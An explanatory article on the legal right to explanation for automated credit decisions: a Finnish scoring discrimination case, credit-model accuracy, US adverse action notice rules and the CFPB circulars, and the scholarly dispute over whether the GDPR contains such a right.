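# The right to explanation for automated decisions, and whether it favours simpler, less accurate models

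## What is being explained, and why accuracy might suffer

A right to explanation legally entitles people to learn how or why an automated decision about them was made. Versions of it exist in American credit law and European Union data protection law, and they matter most to people denied a loan, a contract or work by an automated decision. How much anyone can explain depends partly on the kind of software used, so the subject involves statistics as well as law.

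A credit refusal in Finland illustrates most of the issues. In July 2015 a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties, from a sparsely populated rural area, tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the finance company Svea Ekonomi turned him down. According to *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that follows automated decision-making, he asked why, and the company first replied that it owed him no justification, then that it had relied on a score from an outside service. He complained to a public ombudsman, who investigated for more than a year. He had no missed payments on record, and nobody had looked at his income. The service had scored him on his sex, age, mother tongue and place of residence. Men got fewer points than women because men default more often, and Finnish speakers got fewer than Swedish speakers. He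 would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. A tribunal ruled in 2018 that this was discrimination. According to Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, the ombudsman thought the scoring procedure itself was nothing exceptional.

### From past borrowers to a decision

The scoring service used a model, which is a procedure fitted to past cases that turns data about a person into an output, here a numerical score. To train such a model, a developer collects the records of earlier borrowers, marks each as repaid or defaulted, and has an algorithm adjust the model's internal weights until its outputs match those outcomes as closely as possible. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, says it scores consumers by assigning each to statistical groups of people who had similar data in the past. The Finnish service did a crude version of this, working out how common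 bad credit records were in each group and setting the points to match. At the other extreme, Upstart, an American online lender, reports in its *Letter to Shareholders* for 2025 that its training data contains more than 100 million repayment events.

These records are incomplete because a lender sees who repays only among the people it lent to. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) simulates a population of applicants in which it is known who would default. An earlier lending policy had accepted 69 percent of them, and only 3.3 percent of those accepted would default, compared with 8.7 percent of all applicants. Lenders can't see whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so it is hard for them to find out that a refusal was a mistake. Upstart tries to fill this gap with data on past applicants who borrowed elsewhere, and reports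 that this improved accuracy more than 100 times as much on loans it had not previously won as on other loans.

A lender turns a score into a decision by choosing a threshold, the cut-off between approval and refusal. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, the lender declines the riskiest fifth of applicants. If it declined only the riskiest tenth, some of those applicants would be approved with the same model and the same scores. So a refusal always depends on both the model's output and the lender's choice of threshold. The Finnish applicant must have missed the threshold by no more than the points that separated men from women.

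### Measuring accuracy

Accuracy, in the broad sense, is how well a model's outputs match what later happens. Suppose a developer holds ten past borrowers back from training and then runs the model on them:

| Estimated risk of default | 60% | 40% | 30% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 8% | 5% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | default | repaid | repaid | default | repaid | repaid | repaid | repaid | repaid | repaid |

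With a threshold of 35 percent, the lender would refuse the two riskiest people and lend to the other eight. Two of these ten decisions are wrong, because the borrower at 40 percent repaid and the one at 25 percent did not. The error rate is the share of wrong decisions, here 20 percent.

If the lender ignored the model and lent to everybody, the two defaulters would be the only mistakes. The error rate would again be 20 percent, even though the lender had learned nothing about any applicant. This problem occurs in real credit data because most people repay. *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (2025) gives it as one reason why the share of correct predictions is inadequate on its own. The other reason is that a missed default costs a lender far more than a needless refusal, but the error rate counts them equally.

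For this reason most of the research on credit models reports the AUC (short for "area under the curve"). It is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case, here a defaulter, above a random negative one. Two defaulters and eight repayers make 16 pairs. The defaulter at 60 percent ranks above all eight repayers, and the defaulter at 25 percent ranks above six of them, so the model gets 14 pairs right and its AUC is 14/16, or 0.875. Perfect ranking would give 1. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does treating everybody the same. No threshold enters into it: moving the cut-off from 35 to 50 percent would halve the error rate in the table and leave the AUC where it was. (The AUC has its own blind spot. It depends only on the order of the scores, so a model that overstated everyone's risk threefold could still score 1.)

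Small differences in AUC are reliable only when there are many test cases. *4Cast Lab* (2026), a description of a statistics app, includes a teaching example with 250 simulated loan applicants. On the 51 test cases, logistic regression (a simple method that weights each input and adds up the results) reached an AUC of 0.983. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, reached 0.996, and the model that the app selected as best reached 1.000. With so few test cases, the selected model was statistically tied with all nine alternatives, so its higher score is weak evidence that complexity improved accuracy.

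### Points tables and tree ensembles

An interpretable model is simple enough in form that a person can follow how it reaches each output. The classic example in lending is the scorecard, a table of points. SCHUFA introduced a new one in March 2026, with a scale of 100 to 999 and twelve criteria whose points anyone can add up.

Suppose a woman has no payment defaults on file. SCHUFA gives her 264 points for this. (Someone who had just settled a default would get 100, rising to 152 after two years.) She has made one application for a current account or credit card in the past twelve months, which gives her 82 points; with no applications she would have received 117. She is in her tenth year at the same address, which gives her 63 points out of a possible 94. Her total for these three criteria is 409 points out of 475. The one application lowered her score by 35 points, and it would have lowered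 anyone else's by the same amount, whatever the rest of their record.

Developers usually derive such points from logistic regression, which, as Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, recount, became the industry's default method by the 1990s and still is in regulated retail lending. Each input falls into bands, and each band gets a value, its "weight of evidence", that depends on how common the band is among people who repaid and people who defaulted:

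weight of evidence = ln (share of repayers in the band ÷ share of defaulters in the band)

If 10 percent of repayers but 30 percent of defaulters use most of their card limit, that band of card use is given the value ln(1/3), about −1.1. The regression multiplies these values by fitted coefficients, and the developer rescales the sum into points. In *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020), a conventional 16-variable scorecard sets 500 points at repayment odds of 50 to 1, and every further 20 points doubles the odds. An applicant with 500 points has roughly a 2 percent risk of default, and one with 520 has roughly a 1 percent risk. Converting coefficients into simple points loses some information, and *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) gives this as one reason why such tables predict less well than they could.

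The larger limitation is that each band has the same value for everybody. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that using 85 percent of one's card limit gets the same weight of evidence in an unblemished fifteen-year credit file as in a two-year file with recent late payments. They deliberately built a sharper case into their simulation, one that a single column of points for card use cannot represent. Heavier use always raises the risk of default in long-established files, but in files younger than about 39 months with no serious late payments, it lowers the risk if use is low to begin with.

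Decision trees can let the effect of one input depend on another. A decision tree is a flow chart of questions in which each answer determines the next question. For example, if the oldest account is under three years old, the next question might be whether card use is below 40 percent. A single small tree is easy to read, but gradient boosting, the method used in much current credit research, builds hundreds of trees in sequence, fits each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. A developer could add a row to a scorecard for a combination known to matter, but 250 inputs make 31,125 possible pairs and even more combinations of three.

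The result is a black-box model, meaning one where people cannot follow how the inputs lead to the output. This can happen because the model is complex. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* observes that when models emerge from complex training data, even their designers may not be able to follow them. It can also happen because the model's workings are kept secret. The Finnish scoring system seems to have been simple enough to explain in a paragraph, but the man it refused could not see how it worked until the ombudsman brought that to light.

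The accuracy gained from more complex models varies with the data. On a Taiwanese set of credit defaults, Kanziga and colleagues report an AUC of about 0.72 for plain logistic regression and about 0.78 for boosted trees. This means the trees correctly rank the defaulter as riskier in five or six more of every hundred pairs of a defaulter and a repayer. On survey data from four East African countries, where owning a bank account stood in for creditworthiness, the gap was only about two pairs in a hundred. Such gains also matter to applicants if Upstart is right that separating risks better lets it approve more people, but Upstart sells such models and so has an interest in believing this.

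SCHUFA has gone in the opposite direction, replacing scores that drew on about 250 data points with one based on twelve criteria. It says this simplification lets people calculate the new score themselves. Huertas, in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, repeats the company's assurance that the score still predicts well and that its corporate customers' tests confirm this. He also advises lenders to check whether twelve criteria are enough for their purposes. SCHUFA's most concrete figure is that 83 percent of consumers stay in the same score class. That figure measures agreement with the old score, so it doesn't show which score predicts better for the people who moved.

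### Explaining a system and explaining a decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, distinguish explaining how a system works in general from explaining a specific decision. A system-level explanation covers things like which inputs the model uses and how it classifies people, and an organisation can give it before anybody applies. A decision-level explanation covers the reasons and circumstances of one person's case, so the organisation can give it only after making the decision. In Finland, the fact that the man concerned would have been approved as a woman explained the decision, and was much more useful to him than the system-level fact that the service gave men fewer points than women.

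With a scorecard, the step from one to the other is short, because anyone who has the table can look up their own rows. Even so, the explanation can be incomplete. vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations, quotes a consumer whose SCHUFA rating had slipped to "good" although he could not identify any way his finances had worsened. He found the change neither transparent nor justified. He could work out from the published points where his score came from, but not why SCHUFA chose those criteria and values.

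A bank that uses a black-box model can truthfully tell every applicant that it considers card use, late payments and the age of the credit file, but this doesn't tell rejected applicants why they were rejected. The usual remedy is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model's decision and which may not match what the model did. In *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, Douglas (2025) contrasts this with a decision tree for loans, where one can trace the path from income and credit history to the result. He argues that post-hoc methods only approximate that path, with no guarantee that they are accurate or consistent.

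Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation includes a declined applicant who has a recent serious late payment and is using 53 percent of the available card credit. They ask which factor contributed most to the shortfall in the applicant's score. Compared with a broad sample of people who only just passed, the answer is the late payment. Compared with people who passed despite payment histories more like the applicant's, and who on average use 27 percent of their credit, the answer is card use. Both answers are correct for the comparison behind them, but even with the same applicant and model, the applicant's idea of what to fix would depend on which answer they received.

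Douglas concludes that a right to explanation is workable only with interpretable models, and that society faces a trade-off between explainability and performance because complex models tend to be more accurate. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, think this framing is too narrow for finance, where compliance is a third demand.

The incentive argument is that a developer who has to explain every refusal, and who cannot fully rely on post-hoc explanations, will choose a model that people can read even where a more complex one would predict better. Lenders would then make more bad loans and turn away more people who would have repaid. The argument depends on two empirical claims, that duties to explain steer developers towards simpler models and that those models predict worse.

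## Reasons for refused credit in the United States since the 1970s

American consumer lending is the longest-running test of the first claim, that duties to explain steer developers towards simpler models. In 1976, Congress required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, long before they could score loans with gradient boosting.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 regulates credit bureaus, the companies that compile files on people's borrowing, and the businesses that use their reports. A lender that turned someone down because of a report had to tell them so and name the bureau, so that they could look for mistakes in the file, but it did not have to say what in the file had counted against them. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 banned lenders from discriminating by sex and marital status. In 1976 Congress extended the ban to race, religion, age and other grounds,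 and required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. A federal appeals court later called this requirement "perhaps the most significant" of the 1976 amendments. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes the rules under the Act, quotes the court in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions based on complex algorithms* (2022).

The main purpose of requiring reasons was to deter discrimination, because lenders who know they must explain a decision will hesitate to make it on forbidden grounds. In the Finnish case, an accurate American notice would have had to list the man's sex, which would have been a written admission of breaking the law. The Senate report on the amendments also mentions educating consumers, who could then improve their standing or correct a lender that had acted on wrong information. Both purposes apply however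 the lender decides, and the duty covers loan officers as well as software.

### What the notice must contain

Regulation B, the set of rules that implements ECOA, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses credit, closes an account, worsens the terms or declines a request for a higher limit, it must send a statement of reasons, called the adverse action notice, or tell the person how to get one.

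Under section 1002.9(b)(2) of the regulation, the reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". A lender cannot just cite its internal standards or policies, or tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. Svea Ekonomi's second answer to the Finnish applicant, that it had relied on a score from an outside service, would therefore not have been sufficient in the United States.

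The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the section, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal factor, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. If the age of the applicant's car was decisive, for example, the notice has to say so. If software scores an application and a person then reviews it, the reasons come from whichever stage the applicant failed, or from both if the score was inconclusive.

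The duty is quite weak in one respect, because a lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". It can write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short.

Regulation B sets no number of reasons, but the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The FCRA, as Congress has since amended it, does set a limit. When a credit score contributed to a refusal, the lender must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries into the person's file. These factors are not necessarily the reasons for the refusal, since a bureau's score may be only one of the things the lender considered, so disclosing them does not discharge the lender's separate duty under ECOA. The FCRA duties also depend on where the information came from. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks'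 Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out that when a lender refuses someone after reviewing their rental history, that person's rights depend on how the lender got the record.

### Counting lost points

Lenders and credit bureaus keep a standard list of reasons for refusing credit. Each reason has a short label, called a reason code, which a computer can attach to a refusal and print as a phrase. Regulation B includes a sample paper form with a similar list. The form has 23 ready-made reasons and one open-ended one, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials by Lenders Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

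A lender that uses a scorecard can pick the codes with simple arithmetic. The official commentary describes two acceptable methods. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. The average is taken either from people whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark or from all applicants.

Here is an invented scorecard with a pass mark of 200, and an applicant who scores 140:

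| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 25 | 50 | 25 | 55 | 30 |
| Share of card limit used | 20 | 32 | 12 | 55 | 35 |
| Age of oldest account | 22 | 40 | 18 | 42 | 20 |
| Recent credit applications | 15 | 23 | 8 | 33 | 18 |
| Time in current job | 22 | 32 | 10 | 34 | 12 |
| Time at current address | 36 | 27 | −9 | 29 | −7 |
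| Total | 140 | 204 | 64 | 248 | 108 |

By the first method, her four reasons are, in order, late payments, the age of her oldest account, card use and time in her job. By the second, they are card use, late payments, the age of her oldest account and recent applications. Card use ranks lower by the first method because people who only just pass also tend to use their cards heavily, so she does not stand out next to them. Either notice would be lawful. Sudjianto and Burakov found the same dependence on the comparison group in a complex model, but this example uses a plain table of points, so the problem also occurs without a black-box model.

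A lender may use another method if it gives substantially similar results. Counting the points an applicant falls short of the maximum on each factor is simple, but it can produce unhelpful reasons. If time in the current job carried up to 80 points but hardly anyone got more than 35, almost every refused applicant would seem to have lost many points on that factor, and most notices would give it as a reason.

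The applicant would still not know what to do. If she brought her card use to the average of all applicants, she would gain 35 points and fail again with 175. If she did the same for late payments, she would pass with 205. The lender could easily work this out, but Regulation B does not require it to tell her this, or even how many points she lost on each factor.

### Models that can move only one way

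A boosted-tree model has no column of points to subtract from, and the effect of card use on the score may even change direction. For example, going from 30 to 50 percent of the limit might lower the score, while going from 50 to 70 percent raises it. A notice that gave "card use" as the reason could then be accurate and still leave the applicant unsure whether to use the card less or more.

Developers can rule this out with a monotonic constraint, which lets an input move the score in only one direction, whatever the other inputs are. IE University's *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making* gives the example of income. Higher income should not normally mean a higher risk of default, but an unconstrained model may learn this pattern from the training data. In a constrained tree model, the training algorithm rejects any split that would assign higher earners a greater risk.

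The same idea works for neural networks, which pass their inputs through successive layers of weighted sums and usually apply to each sum a function that never falls as the sum rises. In such a network, if the developer arranges every input so that a larger value means a safer borrower, and forbids negative weights, raising an input can never lower the score. Equifax, one of the three nationwide US credit bureaus, sells neural networks in which each input can push the score only one way, and promotes them as able to supply reason codes. If the product works as Equifax claims, the company has met the duty to give reasons by changing the design of a complex model rather than returning to a scorecard.

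The constraint makes something like counting lost points possible again. Because each input's best value is known in advance, the lender can set one input to that value, hold the others constant, and see how far the score rises. But the losses no longer have to add up. Improving late payments alone might gain an applicant 30 points and improving card use alone 20, while improving both gains 70. The extra 20 points come from the combination, so the lender needs a rule for dividing them between the two inputs. The best-known rule is Shapley values, from game theory.

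A one-way model can let card use matter more in some files than in others, but it cannot represent the pattern in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, where the effect of card use can reverse in young files. The constraint reduces accuracy if such reversals occur among real borrowers, because it discards useful information, but it improves the model if they are an accident of the training sample.

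### Which models lenders chose

Scorecards based on logistic regression remained the norm, but this is weak evidence for the incentive argument. Gradient boosting was only developed around 2000, so for roughly the first 25 years the duty to give reasons could not have kept lenders from using it. Lenders have also had other reasons for caution.

The best evidence on more recent choices comes from FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre that interviewed lenders, regulators and consumer advocates. Its press release, *Adoption of Machine Learning Underwriting Models in U.S. Credit Markets Is Intensifying* (2021), reported that lenders had been slower to adopt machine learning for credit decisions than financial firms had been for other purposes. The full report, *The Use of Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2021), suggests that transparency might matter here because a lender that doesn't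 understand how its model assessed an applicant may be unable to show that it complies with the law. But FinRegLab is referring to three sets of requirements: adverse action notices, fair lending law, and supervisors' expectation that banks test and document their models. All three give lenders a reason to use models that people can understand, and FinRegLab's account does not separate their effects, so a bank with no duty to send notices might still have kept its scorecard to satisfy its supervisor.

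The same report credits new explanation techniques with making machine learning more realistic for lenders than it had been a few years earlier. By 2023, lenders that used machine learning often relied on such tools, according to FinRegLab's summary *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023). So at least some lenders met the demand for explanations by adding tools to a complex model, contrary to what the incentive argument predicts. Others evidently constrained their models. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a paper on consumer lending, tests explanation tools on models that include a boosted-tree model with monotonic constraints. FinRegLab's longer policy analysis, *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), describes a continuing debate over which approach better balances performance and simplicity. Interviews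 can't establish how many lenders took each approach, or how many gave up on complex models altogether.

Lenders that stayed with older methods probably gave up some accuracy. In July 2025 FinRegLab (2025) announced the results of a comparison between logistic regression and machine learning on data from a national credit bureau and a company that aggregates bank account records. It concluded that machine learning and cash-flow data could significantly improve prediction and widen access to credit without increasing defaults. Some of that improvement comes from the cash-flow data, which lenders could also use in a scorecard.

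### The CFPB's circulars

For a time the CFPB was fairly relaxed about complex models. In a July 2020 blog post, it acknowledged that it was unclear how they fitted with adverse action notices, but said the existing rules had "built-in flexibility", according to regreport.info's *CFPB ponders fit between AI and adverse action notices under ECOA* (2020). The bureau's main example was a rule that lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted.

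The CFPB's circular of May 2022 was much stricter. The CFPB read the law as forbidding lenders to use a complex algorithm if this means they cannot give specific and accurate reasons, and said that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. In a footnote, it wrote that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, so lenders must be able to validate their accuracy, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models".

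This comes close to writing the incentive argument into the law. A lender that cannot produce and check its reasons for refusing credit has to use a different model, however well the first one predicts. Lenders are otherwise free to make their models as complex as they like.

In a second circular, issued in September, the CFPB (2023) advised that lenders may not rely on the sample form's checklist when its reasons do not accurately or specifically identify why they refused someone. For instance, if a model refused someone because of their profession, ticking "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. This problem is more likely with complex models, which can use data that nobody had in mind when drafting the form's 23 reasons.

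Lenders' use of machine learning seems to have grown despite the duty to give reasons. FinRegLab wrote in September 2021 that machine learning was effectively deciding applications from tens of thousands of consumers and small businesses each week. In December 2023, a year and a half after the first circular, it put the number at hundreds of thousands. These are loose estimates, and growth might have been faster under a more lenient regulator, but they count against any strong version of the claim that a duty to give reasons keeps lenders from using complex models.

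### The law at the end of 2026

On 12 May 2025, the CFPB, under new leadership, withdrew both circulars in a batch of 67 guidance documents. It gave general grounds in its Federal Register notice (2025). The agency wanted to issue guidance only where this reduced the burden on business, it was cutting back enforcement, and it held that nobody should have been relying on non-binding documents. It did not dispute the reasoning of either circular, and it left open the possibility of reissuing some of the guidance. The law firm Morgan Lewis still listed both circulars as withdrawn in its *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* in April 2026.

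The withdrawal has limited legal effect. Circulars are policy statements and impose no legal requirements on lenders, according to the CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars*. The National Consumer Law Center, a non-profit that supports consumer lawyers, stressed in its guide to the withdrawals (NCLC (2025)) that the statutes, regulations and official commentary had not changed. A lender with a model it cannot understand must therefore give refused applicants the same reasons as before. It may worry less about the CFPB, which has said it will limit its enforcement to what statute requires, but state authorities and other federal agencies can still act, and refused applicants can still sue.

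In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), the rule removes the "effects test", narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The three changes took effect on 21 July, and none of them concerns the duty to give reasons. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued over all three in October.

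The loss of the effects test could still make a notice less useful. Under that test, people could challenge a neutral-looking factor if it disadvantaged one group more than others and had no legitimate business justification. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned, according to PYMNTS, that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending. An applicant whose notice names such a factor now has less to gain from knowing it, unless the courts reject the CFPB's interpretation.

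The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued new guidance on AI in 2026. The advocacy group Better Markets complained that the guidance does not address the risk of models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). ECOA already requires something close to this on paper, so the dispute is largely about whether regulators check that lenders comply.

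From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or an account, and give them a way to correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). This covers far more than four factors, but a complete list of inputs doesn't show the customer which of them mattered. Producing the list takes no more insight into a black-box model than into a scorecard, so this requirement gives a bank little reason to prefer the simpler model.

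## The GDPR and the dispute over whether it contains the right

American credit law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a computer made the decision. European law began with the concern that a computer should not decide alone, and added a right to know how the computer reached its results. Academic lawyers argued, mainly between 2016 and 2019, over whether that right includes an explanation of the decision in a person's own case.

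### France in 1978 and the Directive of 1995

Article 2 of France's data protection law of January 1978 barred courts from basing any assessment of a person's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality, and barred public bodies and companies from basing one solely on such a profile. Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and dispute the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. Programs at the time mostly followed rules that a programmer had written, so an organisation could look up the reasoning.

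The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 covered automated decisions and access to the logic behind them in separate articles. Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affected them and was based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate, for example, their creditworthiness or performance at work. It allowed exceptions, and the only safeguard it named for these was a chance for people to give their point of view. Article 12 let people find out what data an organisation held about them and gave them "knowledge of the logic involved in any automatic processing" of those data, at least where Article 15 applied.

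Each member state writes a directive's goals into its own law, so these provisions came to mean different things in different countries. Germany added a right to ask for the main reasons for an automated decision that had gone against the person asking. Austria added no such right, and most decisions of its data protection commission required only an account of how a system worked. In one decision, though, the commission thought people could also learn the criteria and their weights, as far as trade secrets allowed.

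Trade secrets were a serious obstacle. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a request for information from the credit bureau SCHUFA. Under the ruling, Wachter and colleagues report, people could learn which data had gone into their score, but not how much each item counted or which groups they had been compared with. Few people tried to use Article 15. Edwards and Veale, in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, cite the legal scholars Mendoza and Bygrave, who called it "rarely enforced, poorly understood and easily circumvented".

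### What the GDPR's articles provide

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, replaced the Directive and has applied since May 2018. It binds organisations directly, without national laws to put it into effect, and regulators can fine them up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data.

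The relevant provisions are four articles and one recital, an introductory paragraph that guides interpretation but creates no binding duty by itself. As adopted in 2016, they provide the following:

| Provision | What people get | When | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | Notice of automated decision-making, with "meaningful information about the logic involved", its significance and its envisaged consequences | When the controller collects data from them, or within a month if it obtains the data elsewhere | Yes |
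| Article 15 | The same information | Whenever they ask | Yes |
| Article 22 | A right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with serious effects; under some exceptions, human intervention and a chance to give their view and contest the decision | Human intervention and contest: after the decision | Yes |
| Recital 71 | The safeguards of Article 22, and an explanation of the decision | After the decision | No |

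The other articles refer to Article 22, so its limits matter most. It covers only solely automated decisions, meaning those taken without meaningful human involvement, that have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree. How much human involvement is meaningful became the issue in litigation by Uber drivers. Recital 71 gives online credit applications and online recruitment as examples. Controllers may still automate such decisions if this is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or explicitly consented to by the person. An online lender will normally rely on the contract or consent. It must then let a refused applicant have a person intervene, give their view and contest the result.

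If the Finnish applicant had asked for his loan in 2019 instead of 2015, the GDPR would have required the company to tell him in advance that software would decide, give him a meaningful account of its logic, and warn him of the possible consequences. After the refusal, he could have requested the same information again and had an employee look at his case. But none of the articles that set out these requirements uses the word "explanation". Only Recital 71 mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached".

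Edwards and Veale find the arrangement paradoxical because the main right in Article 22 is to avoid solely automated decisions, yet the explanation is a safeguard for people who have lost that right, often by consenting. Controllers may use sensitive data, such as race or health, in these decisions only under stricter conditions and with separate safeguards. To invoke those safeguards, a person may first have to know that the model relied on such data, which they would need an explanation to find out.

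### How the explanation ended up in a recital

The European Commission's 2012 proposal for the GDPR contained no right to explanation. In November 2013 a committee of the European Parliament added one to the article that became Article 22. The amendment would have given people a right to a human assessment and to "an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". The committee also wanted the article to cover decisions based "predominantly" on automated processing, so that controllers could not avoid it by adding a little human involvement.

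The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, had a different version by December 2014. Its article kept human intervention and the chance to give one's view and contest the decision, but the Council put the explanation in a recital. The final text follows the Council on this point and leaves out "predominantly".

Wachter and colleagues, who traced this history, infer that the legislators deliberately made the explanation non-binding. This is convincing for Article 22, because Parliament asked for a binding right there and did not get it. It is less convincing for Article 15, because the phrase that moved was never part of that article. In *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, Selbst and Powles reply that negotiators may have thought Articles 12 to 15 already covered the point.

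The move also made it unclear what "such assessment" refers to. In Parliament's draft, it meant the human assessment just mentioned, but the recital has "human intervention" instead. If the phrase still means the human review, an employee who upheld a refusal could satisfy even a binding version of Recital 71 by giving their own reasons, without explaining the model.

### The claim that the law creates the right

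The dispute began with *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (Goodman and Flaxman, 2016), a short paper for machine-learning researchers. Goodman and Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would "effectively create" a right for people to ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them.

They wanted explanations partly because discrimination can arise without anyone intending it. In their simulation, every loan applicant has a 95 percent chance of repaying, whatever their race. The lender approves applicants only if the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for their chance of repaying is above 90 percent. In samples of 500 people, non-white applicants got no loans when they made up less than 30 percent of the population, because the lender had too little data on them to be confident.

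The paper's legal argument took only a few sentences. An early version relied on Recital 71, which is not binding, while a later one relied on Articles 13 and 14. The paper is also imprecise about what the right covers. The abstract describes an explanation of a decision, but the minimum set out in the body would not explain why a particular applicant was refused. It is a general account of how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, such as whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan for a minority applicant.

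Goodman and Flaxman assumed that models that can represent more complex patterns are harder to interpret, and thought that neural networks were perhaps the hardest. Other commentators went further and warned that the GDPR would make deep learning illegal.

### The reply that it gives only advance information

Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the GDPR contains only a "right to be informed" about how a system works in general. They examined each possible source of a right to an explanation of a specific decision and rejected all of them.

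Wachter and colleagues began with Recital 71. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a recital may help to interpret a rule but "cannot in itself constitute such a rule". Wachter and colleagues considered the minimum safeguards in Article 22 unambiguous, which would leave nothing for the recital to clarify. They are right that the recital creates no duty on its own. But the article requires "suitable measures", including "at least" the three it names, and does not define what else might be suitable. A court could use the recital to fill that gap, as Wachter and colleagues accept.

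Articles 13 and 14 usually require a controller to provide information about automated decision-making when it collects the data. Those who deny that the GDPR contains the right argue that there is no decision to explain at that point, so the information can only be about the system. On its face this is their best argument. Selbst and Powles object that a trained model generally gives the same output for the same inputs, so someone who had a complete account of the model and knew their own data could work out the decision in advance.

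This is true of SCHUFA's new points table, but only if the controller discloses the whole model and the model is simple enough for the person to apply. A controller might disclose only how important each input is on average, and Selbst and Powles admit that people with unusual cases may learn nothing from this. They reply that the information is then not meaningful to those people, and the law requires it to be. So in practice a system-level explanation doesn't always explain an individual decision, and the real disagreement is about what "meaningful" requires.

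Article 15 is harder to fit with Wachter and colleagues' argument, because people can use it after a decision. They point out that its wording is identical to that of Articles 13 and 14, and that "envisaged consequences" refers to the future, as does the German version's reference to intended effects. If legislators had wanted Article 15 to cover individual decisions, they could have used the phrase in Recital 71. Practice under the Directive seemed to confirm this, since Germany would hardly have needed a separate right to the main reasons for a decision if "the logic involved" had already included them.

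These arguments are suggestive but not conclusive. The word "envisaged" applies only to the consequences, and nothing limits "the logic involved" to the future. Edwards and Veale also note that Recital 63, which comments on Article 15, mentions the consequences of processing without calling them envisaged. Selbst and Powles observe that the German and Austrian practice comes from only two countries and consists of non-binding interpretations of a law that the GDPR has replaced.

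### Information that people can use

Selbst and Powles base their own case on the text of Articles 13 to 15. The Directive gave people "knowledge of the logic", while the GDPR gives them "meaningful information" about it. They argue that this information must be meaningful to the person concerned, who is presumably not a technical expert, and should be judged by what that person can do with it. At a minimum, it should let people exercise their rights, for example by contesting a decision or working out whether they have a discrimination claim. The French and Dutch versions of the GDPR support this reading, since both use a word meaning "useful" where the English has "meaningful".

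This test does not always require an explanation of the individual decision. If the Finnish applicant had learned that the scoring service gave men fewer points than women, he could have suspected discrimination without knowing his own total. Being told only that the service used "statistical methods" would have been useless to him. But an applicant refused because of a mistake in his file would need to know enough about his own data and its effect to find the mistake.

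The argument is weak where it infers a right to understand a decision from a right to contest it. Wachter and colleagues note that under the UK's Data Protection Act of 1998, people could demand a new decision but had no way to assess the old one. Article 22 could work the same way, giving people a second chance but leaving them to guess what to say in their favour.

Regulators did not settle the matter either. In October 2017 the Article 29 Working Party, the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, published draft guidelines that both sides could cite. The Working Party wrote that people could challenge a decision only "if they fully understand how it has been made and on what basis", but also that Article 15 involved "a more general form of oversight" rather than an explanation of a particular decision.

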